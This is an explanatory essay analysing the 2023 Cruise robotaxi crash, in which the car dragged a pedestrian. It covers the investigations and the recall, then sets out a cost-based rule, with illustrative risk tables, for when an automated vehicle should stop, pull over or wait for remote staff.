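On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal paused in front of an oncoming Nissan. Its driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM).

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. The table lists the main events from Exponent's timeline.

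| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation triggers a fault response |
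| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

During the pull-over, the car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise's software based its response to a collision partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. It cautiously treated any unclassified object as a vulnerable person, so its failure to keep recognising the woman as a pedestrian did not cause the pull-over.

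The software got the location of the impact wrong. It estimated the location from the object positions it had tracked just before the collision. The woman was lying too close and too low for the relevant laser sensors to detect most of her. They could detect only a raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

A side impact called for a less severe response than a frontal one, so the software selected a stop in the outermost lane rather than an emergency stop, which would have kept the car in place. The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the car's position and moved it forward. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed still even though the software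 misjudged the impact.

The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). It ended early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the car's monitor classified the mismatch between the wheels as a failed speed sensor, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. This was technically a false alarm, because the sensor had not failed, but it prevented worse injuries. If an engineer had made the monitor less sensitive to reduce unneeded stops, the car might have dragged her farther.

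#### Could the car have waited?

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Exponent similarly concludes that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on its data, and the published version has many redactions. Smith (2024) also notes that Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM. The conclusion about human drivers is still fairly persuasive because it is unfavourable to Cruise.

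Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach, an event Tandon and colleagues also describe. Cruise was under pressure, but Koopman cites no document linking that pressure to the pull-over rule. Cruise also had a safety reason for the rule, since a car left in a lane can cause a second crash.

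### What Cruise's recall changed

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pull-over and the dragging. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide. It then recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a defect that could make the car pull over when it should remain stationary after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the software and said the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new rule works. It may have improved the way the software locates an impact, or it may have required stronger evidence before any pull-over. Requiring stronger evidence would leave more cars standing in traffic after minor collisions.

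Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had one every three and a half months to three years. Before the crash, Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, too few miles to reveal a problem this rare.

### When the fallback has its own risk

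Cruise's recalls show that neither moving nor braking is safe in every situation. In the 2023 recall, NHTSA said that extra movement after a crash could injure someone or cause another crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, from a later recall, lists rear-end collisions as a risk of unexpected braking.

By the cost rule, any chance that the stop itself causes an accident raises the probability of danger needed to justify stopping. The rule compares stopping with driving on as normal, but a robotaxi can often do something in between, such as driving slowly to the next exit. Let p be the probability that continuing as normal would cause a serious crash. Driving slowly leaves a share r of that danger and adds a risk of its own, q_slow. Stopping in the lane removes the original danger but adds the risk q_stop. If the crashes are equally bad and the delay is negligible by comparison,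 the car should stop in its lane when:

p > (q_stop − q_slow) / r

The risk of a stop grows with its length. In the invented examples below, each minute stopped in a lane of an elevated road carries a one in 10,000 chance of a serious collision, and each minute stopped on a side street carries a one in a million chance. Driving slowly to a safer place adds a risk of one in 10,000 on the elevated road and one in 100,000 on the side street, and leaves 20% of the original danger in both cases.

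| Place | Wait for help | Risk from stopping in the lane | Stop there if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated road | 2 minutes | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Elevated road | 100 minutes | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 20 |
| Side street | 100 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 2,200 |

The longer wait on the elevated road raises the threshold about a hundredfold, even though the car and its alarm are the same. A company that sets one threshold for every road will therefore stop its cars too often on some roads or too rarely on others. The right threshold also depends on traffic, because a stopped car is less likely to be hit when few others are passing, and on speed, because an impact at 80 km/h has four times the energy of one at 40 km/h.

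The risk to a stopped car also depends on how many others in the fleet have stopped, because they all wait for the same staff. A designer may reasonably assume that staff can reach one failed car in a few minutes. When 100 fail together, each waits longer for help, as cars did for remote assistance in the San Francisco blackout, and the same stop becomes much more dangerous.

The Cruise crash calls for comparing moving at once with waiting for someone to look instead. Suppose a stationary car on that street had a one in 100,000 chance per minute of causing an equally serious crash. Waiting a minute would be worthwhile if the chance that someone was trapped and that remote staff would notice was above one in 100,000. That chance was far higher, because the car had just hit something that its software treated as a person.

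### Stay, pull over or drive on slowly

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise's scale of responses to equipment faults, reproduced by Exponent, depended mainly on what the car could still do. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift. As faults became more serious, it finished only its current trip, pulled over, or slowed gradually while steering away from junctions. If the main driving system failed completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. A car that cannot steer reliably may have no better choice, but the scale doesn't show how dangerous stopping there is.

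Kröger and Brettin consider where the car stopped as well as why, and ask what a remote operator should do next. The table summarises their analysis.

| Where the car has stopped | After an equipment fault | After leaving its operating envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Try to reach the shoulder if the car can still move safely | Check immediately whether the trip can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Usually stay; consider the next exit if the spot is too dangerous | Stay, or rejoin traffic if conditions improve and merging is safe enough |
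| Lane of a city or rural road | Move aside unless the fault makes that riskier | Move aside slowly if the conditions allow it |
| Side of a city or rural road | Stay until someone can collect the car | Rejoin traffic once the cause has gone |

Stopping in a motorway lane is usually the worst outcome in their analysis, but moving away has dangers too. The operator's connection could drop halfway, or the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane. Drivers who have been steering round the stationary car may also be surprised when it moves. If a car has stopped on the shoulder because of rain, staying there can be safer than rejoining fast traffic, even after the rain ends.

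The risk levels behind these comparisons are illustrative, not measured, and Kröger and Brettin warn that the order could change with real data. They also consider only private cars. A shoulder with space for one car may not have space for a whole fleet, so pulling over might not have solved the problem in Wuhan.

The international standard ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement before a vehicle resumes driving from a minimal risk condition. Such a rule could have prevented the dragging if it had applied to the Cruise car's first stop. But it could also keep a fleet stranded if the failure that stopped the cars cut them off from the people who must release them. A company could reduce that problem by letting cars move a short distance to a safer place without approval, except after a collision.

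Kröger and Brettin propose that cars should drive only where they can reach an acceptable stopping place. The simulated drone followed a similar rule, crossing a road only after it had found a way to land on the far side. A robotaxi might avoid an elevated road with no shoulder, or use it only when traffic is light. Some trips would take longer every day, but the car could stop more safely on the rare occasions when it needed to.
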